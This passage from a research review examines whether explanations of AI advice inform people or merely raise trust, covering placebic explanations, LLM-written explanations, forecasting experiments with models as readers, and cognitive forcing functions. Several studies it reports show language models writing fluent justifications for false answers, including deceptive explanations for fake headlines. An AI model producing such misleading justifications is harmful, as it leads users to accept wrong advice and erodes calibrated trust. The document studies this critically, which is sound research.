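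Compared with recommendations alone, explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. The ratings therefore matched performance on whether explanations helped, but not on which kind was better.

Opinions also changed with the task. In a second experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the food themselves, and 62% preferred the photographs. The task forced them to study the explanations, and the researchers suspect they favoured the kind that took less thought.

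The 2020 experiments concern reliance because they tested people while the AI was still advising them. Shymanski and colleagues applied the same criticism to learning. Their comparison with empty text adds another reason for it, since a survey that cannot distinguish an empty explanation from a useful one is a poor measure of an explanation's content.

In an earlier chess study, *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) had 60 people play simplified endgames on three consecutive days, with some games each day played without help. One group practised alone, and another saw the best move highlighted. Two more groups saw the highlighted move with a written reason. One of these groups got reasons based only on the chess program's own calculations, while the other got reasons that could also mention captures, checks and checkmates.

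The group given the fullest reasons won significantly more unaided games than the people who practised alone or saw only highlighted moves. Highlighting the best move without a reason brought no significant benefit. The study had no placebic group, so the gain over highlighting combines the presence effect (getting any reason at all) with the content effect (what the reason says).

In this study, people's opinions broadly matched their results. At the end of each day, participants said whether they believed they had improved, and the group with the fullest reasons gave higher ratings than both of those groups on all three days. So people can sometimes tell when an explanation is helping them. Asking them whether they have improved may be better than asking whether they enjoyed the agent.

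Even here, people's ratings of their own improvement matched their performance only loosely. The group given the fullest reasons already rated its improvement higher on the first day, when the groups did not yet differ in performance. It also gave higher ratings than the other group with written reasons on the second and third days, although it did not win significantly more games. With about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference in skill. The fuller reasons may instead have made people feel they were improving faster than they were.

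Performance tests do not show whether people would choose to use a system outside an experiment. In the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to choose an exercise before they saw the AI's suggestion and a contrastive explanation. They did not learn significantly less than people who saw the same kind of explanation at the start, but they felt less competent and less free to make their own choices. Test scores alone would give a designer no reason to prefer either version, but users might well abandon the one they disliked.

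## Explanations written by language models

Researchers wrote most of the placebic explanations in these experiments by hand and took some care to keep them empty. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rarely produce empty text. If someone asks a model why an answer is correct, it usually writes a fluent paragraph of reasons, even when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT why it is correct that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. About half do, but ChatGPT wrote a justification for the false claim that included population figures.

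A reader who checks the figures in a paragraph like this can learn something, even if only that the answer is wrong, so the paragraph is not placebic in the strict sense.

The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Kim and colleagues set this problem aside and count any supporting details as an explanation.

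This makes it harder to know what readers are responding to. A long, well-organized paragraph full of numbers might persuade them because of the numbers, or only because of its length and organization.

### Swapped explanations of energy forecasts

In May 2026 Lukassen and colleagues tried to distinguish between these two possibilities. A forecasting program predicted a French household's electricity use for 60 weeks, based on the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each explained every forecast for a reader without technical training, in at most 200 words.

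The same two models were then instructed to act as readers with a limited background in statistics. In the main task, they judged whether each forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5 to 15%, by 15 to 30% or by more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

In one experiment, which served as a placebic control, the models saw each forecast without an explanation, with its own explanation, or with one swapped in from a different week. The swapped explanations were therefore not strictly placebic.

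| | No explanation | Swapped | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1's confidence | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o's confidence | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 |
| Judgments with a confidence of 3 | 19% | 16% | 6% |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. Their significance tests only partly support this. Real explanations clearly raised confidence compared with none (*p* = 0.0015), but the result for swapped explanations was borderline (*p* = 0.051). The difference between real and swapped explanations was not significant (*p* = 0.12), but the researchers ran no equivalence test on confidence. In their statistical model, the estimated content effect is about 60% as large as the presence effect, and the data are compatible with a larger content effect.

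For DeepSeek-R1, the content effect (0.19) was about twice the presence effect (0.09). GPT-4o's confidence was the same with real explanations as with none, and slightly higher with swapped ones.

Real and swapped explanations also changed the distribution of confidence ratings differently. Without an explanation, the models gave a confidence of 3 in 19% of judgments and 4 in the rest. The share of 3s fell to 6% with real explanations, but only to 16% with swapped ones. Most of the rise in average confidence with swapped explanations came from 15 ratings of 5, and only two of those 15 judgments were correct. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that the content of the explanations did matter.

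Even if real and swapped explanations had raised confidence equally, content they shared might have been the cause. The language models were instructed to say how much confidence the reader could place in the forecast. In a published example, GPT-4o mentions the program's typical error and writes that the reader can "reasonably trust the prediction", give or take 25 kilowatt-hours. (The forecast was 33 kilowatt-hours too low.) The typical error was the same for every week, so this part of an explanation was just as accurate after the swap. A reader who noticed it would have had a reason to feel more confident with either text.

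Another of the five experiments also compared real explanations with no explanations. Confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, but this time the increase was not significant (*p* = 0.62).

The accuracy results are hard to interpret because the task was difficult. The true error was between 5 and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time. The models did no better than this with any kind of explanation. Perhaps nobody could have judged the errors from the information provided, in which case even an excellent explanation would not have helped.

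Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy was equivalent with real and swapped explanations. They required a 95% probability that any difference was negligible, but found a probability of only 43%.

In a test of learning, the models studied five example forecasts, with or without explanations, and then judged a new forecast that had no explanation. Accuracy was 40.5% after examples with explanations and 36.4% after examples without them, but the difference was not significant. Average confidence was 3.57 in both groups, so any boost in confidence from the explanations did not carry over to the new forecast.

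### Forecasts based on distorted data

The most worrying result came when Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the program's input. They changed the previous week's electricity use to about 51 kilowatt-hours for weeks in the cold season and about 328 for weeks in the warm season. The average was 178. They altered the figures for the six weeks before that similarly. The program then made new forecasts, the language models wrote new explanations, and readers judged whether each forecast was reliable.

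The readers recognized 30% of the distorted forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. They accepted 98% of the normal forecasts with explanations, up from 95% without. The explanations apparently made them more willing to call any forecast reliable, much as a persuasive explanation leads people to follow both right and wrong advice more often.

GPT-4o caught only 5% of the distorted forecasts without explanations and less than 1% with them, so the overall drop is mostly due to DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 55% to 29%.

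These explanations were real, in that they accurately described how the distorted figures had led to the forecast, but they made a strange calculation sound normal. The experiment had no swapped explanations, so it cannot show whether the content of the text or its mere presence reassured the readers. If the content did, explanations that pointed out the odd figures might have helped them catch more of the bad forecasts.

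### Models in place of human readers

None of these experiments involved people. Lukassen and colleagues say that their results only resemble human behaviour and are not direct evidence about how people think. They suspect that people would be misled even more, because people are more easily swayed by fluent writing, but they did not test this.

The instructions also make it hard to compare the models with the people at Langer's copier, who had not been asked to evaluate a reason. The prompt told the models to think carefully, listed the steps to follow and said they could use any explanation to understand the forecast better.

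*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compared a language model's predictions with those of human readers. In the study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. A language model made the same yes-or-no predictions and agreed with the people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, where chance would give about 50%. Perfect agreement was impossible because people also disagree with one another, but a substitute this inaccurate could easily miss a real effect of a few percentage points or show a false one.

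Results can also depend on the choice of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave many models choices between risky options and asked some of them to explain their answers. Writing a one-sentence explanation moved most of the conversational models closer to the choices of a perfectly rational agent, but moved Claude 4.5 Haiku further away. More than half of the models trained for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed. The models were writing explanations, not reading them, but the variation is a reason not to treat one or two models as typical readers.

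GPT-4o, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, were also old by the time the paper appeared, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. A newer model might well detect that an explanation describes the wrong week, or that a household supposedly used almost no electricity in January.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence about people. In a preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers.

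The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's, and how they rated Theta's justification for its answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Theta gave | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Justification when right | Justification when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
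| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased agreement with both, and people rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. These figures alone don't show that people read the explanations.

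But three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said the country had more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million. Another said the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not (*p* = 0.002). Some people were clearly reading for meaning. In written comments, 19 people said they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself, and one had worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%.

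When Theta's own explanation showed that its answer was wrong, more than two thirds of answers still followed Theta. That was close to the 73% when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, so the contradictory explanations seem to have made little difference.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers did not create the contradictions or assign them at random. They occurred in only three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less believable even without the contradictions. A stronger test would have given some people the Brazil explanation as written and others a version with false but consistent figures.

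Sources, unlike explanations, made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The AI was right half the time, and people's overall accuracy was about 53% with sources alone, 48% with explanations alone and 45% with neither.

However, 189 of the 308 participants did not click on any links. Adding links to a right answer still raised the rating of its justification from 2.58 to 4.45. Unopened links may work rather like a placebic reason, by making an answer look supported. When the answer was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time and those who did not 24%, compared with about 20% when there were no links. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on opening the links, although people who click may be more careful anyway.

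### Reasons to believe false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that argue for the wrong conclusion. They had GPT-3, an older language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for real and fake news headlines. Then 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could change their ratings after seeing the AI's verdict. About half saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation.

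A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines by more than labels did. No group received placebic explanations, so the extra 0.32 points combine the effect of being given any explanation with the effect of its content.

People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move toward the wrong answer, in which case the deceptive explanations were not necessarily more convincing. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by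 three after a deceptive one.

The researchers also looked at whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the AI's verdict had to be correct if the explanation was true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (*p* = 0.02), which suggests that they noticed when a reason did not support the conclusion. For true headlines, invalid explanations created slightly more doubt than valid ones, but the difference was not significant. The study used only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, which may explain some of these differences.

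Danry and colleagues present the result as contributing to the understanding of placebic information, but a valid explanation, such as "This is true because it really happened," can still give the reader no information. They also describe Folkes as extending Langer's finding that people respond to reasons regardless of quality, but Folkes's results were evidence against that finding.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia statements. It labels the sample statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive, although black boxes are in fact orange. This mistake does not affect the main results, but it shows how easily researchers can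 lose track of which explanations are misleading.

### Human studies from 2026

More recent experiments also find that explanations from language models increase reliance, but their results differ on whether this improves decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed AI predictions more often when the predictions came with explanations. Reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones, and people's average accuracy did not improve. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, which suggests they spent at least some time on the text.

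*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested several kinds of explanation on people who could not easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and half of the solutions were wrong. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards an answer.

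| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was 21 points with the trace, 21 with arguments on both sides, and 6 with the solution alone. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

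People's opinions of the explanations again differed from their results. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 57% of the reasoning traces. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, had generated the one-sided arguments to support answers it had not produced.

The people who predicted GPT-4's answers also gained more confidence than accuracy from explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people judging explanations of fake reviews strongly preferred text from a language model to highlighted words, especially for satisfaction and ease of understanding. These ratings do not measure whether the text would have helped anyone spot a fake.

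As of December 2026, no published human experiment appears to have compared placebic explanations with ones from a current language model. Recruiting enough people for this comparison is feasible. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divided 1,277 people into seven groups and asked them to judge whether texts were written by humans or AI. Six groups saw different kinds of explanation and one saw only the texts. Adding an eighth group of about 180 people who saw empty explanations would have given the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from the explanations' content.

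## Empty explanations in use, and ways to make people check the content

A company can gain from explaining its AI system even if users learn nothing from the explanation. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. A loan applicant who receives reasons that help them challenge a rejection is both. But a company may explain a recommendation to make users feel comfortable and keep using the product, or to get them to buy something. The company is then the beneficiary, and users are only the audience.

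Weller worried that a company might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users", and used the copier experiment to illustrate this. He presented it as a possibility, not a known practice. He gave only the agreement rates for small favours. For big favours, the empty reason did not raise agreement, which suggests that soothing may work less well when users have more to lose.

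Eiband and colleagues quoted Weller's worry as a reason for their study of the meal app. They compared the deliberate use of placebic texts to "dark patterns", which are designs that trick people into doing things they otherwise would not. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that companies could go further and tailor explanations to what they know about users' biases.

A company can also deliberately mislead people with informative explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller loan. The bank leaves out that its model would also have approved her if she were a man. Comparing this explanation with a placebic one would not expose the problem, because the applicant does learn something from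 it.

### Harm that designers do not intend

Explanations can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary sentences, another used sentences without reasons, and the third displayed only numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was, but nobody told the viewers what they meant or which action each one belonged to.

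Viewers with a background in AI found the third robot the hardest to understand, yet thought it was more intelligent. They associated numbers with logical thinking, and many expected to be able to act on them later. Viewers without this background thought the robot was intelligent because they could not understand the numbers.

The numbers were not strictly placebic, because they contained information an expert with the right labels could have used. But the viewers had no labels, so those who thought the numbers would be actionable were mistaken.

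Shymanski and colleagues cite Ehsan and Riedl as finding that placebic explanations can cause misplaced trust. But Ehsan and Riedl mention placebic explanations only as an example of deliberate deception, and their own evidence is about the numbers.

### The case for harmless uses

Eiband and colleagues also suggested that placebic text could serve as a harmless placeholder until a system has enough information for a real explanation. A meal app might need this for a new user, for example. But the app could instead show an honest notice, such as "We don't know enough about you yet to explain this choice." The user would then learn that the recommendation is not very personal, which placebic text would hide.

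In their chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues argue that the right explanation depends on the situation. A self-driving car need not explain the detour it takes every day to a passenger who already trusts it. They consider actionable explanations necessary for important problems and for users who want to learn. They think placebic explanations suit people who want only a "sanity check" or who are not experts. Their example is a patient who wants to know that a prescription recommended by software treats their illness, but not how the drug works.

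The explanation "This medicine lowers blood pressure" is short but not necessarily placebic, because it would alert a patient who had come about an ear infection. A placebic version would be "We recommend this medicine because it is suitable for you", which the software could print with any prescription, right or wrong. An explanation needs some content to serve as a sanity check, since a check is useful only if it can fail.

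Whether an empty text does harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Suppose it makes people follow all advice slightly more often, and the advice is right a fraction *a* of the time. If following right advice brings a benefit *G* and following wrong advice a loss *L*, the text helps on average only if

*L*/*G* < *a*/(1 − *a*).

Advice that is right 95% of the time does more good than harm on average only if the loss from a wrong recommendation is less than 19 times the benefit from a right one. A meal app would probably meet this condition, but software that sometimes recommends a dangerous drug might not. A patient's wish for a short explanation does not change the calculation.

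The benefits of reassurance are also uncertain. Neither Tulsa experiment found that placebic explanations satisfied people significantly more than no explanation. They seemed to raise trust in the meal app, but more trust is not always good. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, however, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These are correlations, but they suggest that a text that only raised trust would replace some mistakes with others.

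Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a message that was close to empty reassurance. When people answering science questions had little trust in the AI, they saw "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before its recommendation, although the AI was not doing any extra reasoning. The message did not improve people's accuracy or help them decide when to rely on the AI.

### What should restore attention

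According to Langer's 1978 account, people attend to content when a message has an unfamiliar structure or when responding takes effort. Ehsan and Riedl draw on this account to recommend designing explanations that encourage reflection instead of acceptance. If Langer's account is right, people should read explanations more carefully when the stakes are higher, when the format changes or when they have to give their own answer first. The effect of content should then grow, and people should become better at telling right advice from wrong.

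The comparison with Langer's copier study is imperfect, though. Agreeing to a big favour took effort, so people had a reason to think before saying yes. Agreeing with AI advice is usually easier than checking it, so making a task harder could push people towards the advice.

The most direct way to make people check the content is to tell them to think, as Folkes did in her last study. But people in her earlier studies had already distinguished good reasons from selfish ones without being told to, so the instructions may not have corrected any lack of attention.

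Maymin and Langer (2021), in *Cognitive biases and mindfulness*, tried to induce mindfulness with exercises unrelated to the later task. Thirty-two people compared computer-generated patterns, looked for a missing fruit in a photograph, tried to see both a vase and two faces in a drawing, and wrote down three new things they noticed around them. Another 39 people did an easier version, and 38 did no exercises. Everyone then answered questions testing for 22 cognitive biases, such as overconfidence and the tendency to settle on the first answer that comes to mind.

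Compared with the other two groups combined, the group given the full exercises gave more of the answers usually considered rational on 19 of the 22 questions. It scored about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. If each question were an independent coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about once in 2,300 attempts.

However, the questions were not independent, because the same people answered all of them. A group with a few more people familiar with such puzzles would probably score higher on many questions. Maymin and Langer collected no data on education or other background to show whether the groups were similar. They also analysed only people who finished the survey, and the harder exercises could have led some less patient people to quit.

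None of the questions involved judging advice or the reasons for it, so even if the effect is real, a user who notices three new things in the room may still accept an empty explanation on the screen. Adding a placebic and an informative explanation to the same design would test this directly.

### Making people pause or answer first

There is better evidence for interventions that interrupt people while they are deciding. These interventions, called cognitive forcing functions, come from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to catch mistaken diagnoses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions, in which people had to click to see an AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it.

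The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and similarity of flavour. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so a careful reader could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

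| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to slow down helped them catch the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the gain. People may have become more sceptical of all advice as well as better at checking it.

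The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. It also had no placebic group, so it does not show whether people who rejected wrong advice noticed that an ingredient was missing from the list or ignored the explanation and relied on what they saw.

The improvement made the task slower and less convenient for users. The waiting version added six and a half minutes of delay over 13 questions. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), and they tended to catch fewer mistakes with designs they liked and trusted more.

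Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others when the measure counted both the ingredient removed and its replacement. The two groups benefited similarly in choosing which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% among the others.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, yet people still accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high. Requiring a first answer is evidently not enough to prevent over-reliance. Making highly trusting users wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance and improved their accuracy, though the researchers tested this on only one task.

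The researchers also found that arguments against the AI's recommendation were less useful when shown every time than when shown only at moments of high trust. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting users who always saw these arguments did worse than those who never saw them. This fits Langer's idea that people stop attending to a familiar form, although users may also have learned that the arguments were often wrong. Choosing the right moment is difficult in practice. The researchers asked users to rate their trust after every decision and could not predict it accurately from behaviour alone.

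The type of interruption matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. Some people first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others considered what would happen if a step changed, and the rest did both exercises or neither.

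People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the study does not show that either exercise reduces over-reliance. The what-if group over-relied most often, even though users considered those questions more helpful.

Uneven dropout makes the comparison less certain. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group with no exercise and only 45 in the group with the exercise on assumptions. Those 45 may have been unusually patient. But 59 people finished in the group with both exercises, so tedium alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

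Interruptions can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies, cognitive forcing made people more inclined to accept automated advice. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

### Raising the stakes

Two recent projects tested whether people treat AI advice more carefully when mistakes cost them money, and their results differ. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI's advice was nearly always wrong, and people could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

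Among people with access to AI, these financial stakes raised the share of correct answers in three experiments, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. In the first two, people could choose whether to see the advice, and those with money at stake asked for it less often. In the third, the advice appeared automatically, so those with money at stake must have rejected more of it.

The improvement was far from complete. In the first two experiments, people with money at stake but no AI answered 33% and 27% of questions correctly. They declined to answer 21% and 41% of the time, compared with 2% and 8% among those with AI. Because the AI's advice was almost always wrong, distrusting everything it produced more would have improved people's results as much as checking it carefully.

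In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), participants diagnosed a fictional bone disease in X-rays of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was correct in 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild, and they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening, and they could earn £4.50 but needed 90% accuracy for the full amount.

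With AI support, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis but accepted significantly more wrong advice, and was no more accurate overall. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure. One would expect this if checking takes more effort than agreeing.

The result needs to be replicated, since only 52 people remained in the analysis. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the invented disease and larger bonus may not have made it feel more serious. The longer decision times are the main sign that the stakes had some effect.

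People could avoid a loss on the film questions by declining to answer, whereas everyone had to diagnose the X-rays. Higher stakes may make people more cautious when they have a safe alternative and more dependent on advice when they do not. Neither project compared kinds of explanation, so neither shows whether higher stakes make people read reasons more closely.

### The combination nobody has tested

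Eiband and colleagues proposed testing placebic explanations in "a big-effort condition" with high-risk decisions, such as those in medicine. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the stakes or effort of a decision while comparing placebic explanations with real ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also left tasks with serious consequences to future work.

An experiment could give people no explanation, a placebic one or a real one, at low or high stakes. Langer's account predicts that the placebic explanation would raise agreement with the advice at low stakes, but that only the real one would do so at high stakes. Researchers would need to vary the effort of following the advice separately from the consequences of a mistake, because only the effort is closely comparable to the size of the favour in Langer's copier study.

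The study would have to be large. Suppose the content effect is zero at low stakes and 0.3 standard deviations at high stakes. Researchers would need about 350 people in each of the six groups, or about 2,100 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited 3,132 people across their experiments, so a study of this size is feasible online with small bonuses. Running it with medical decisions would be much harder. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited only 20 doctors for each condition because few were available.
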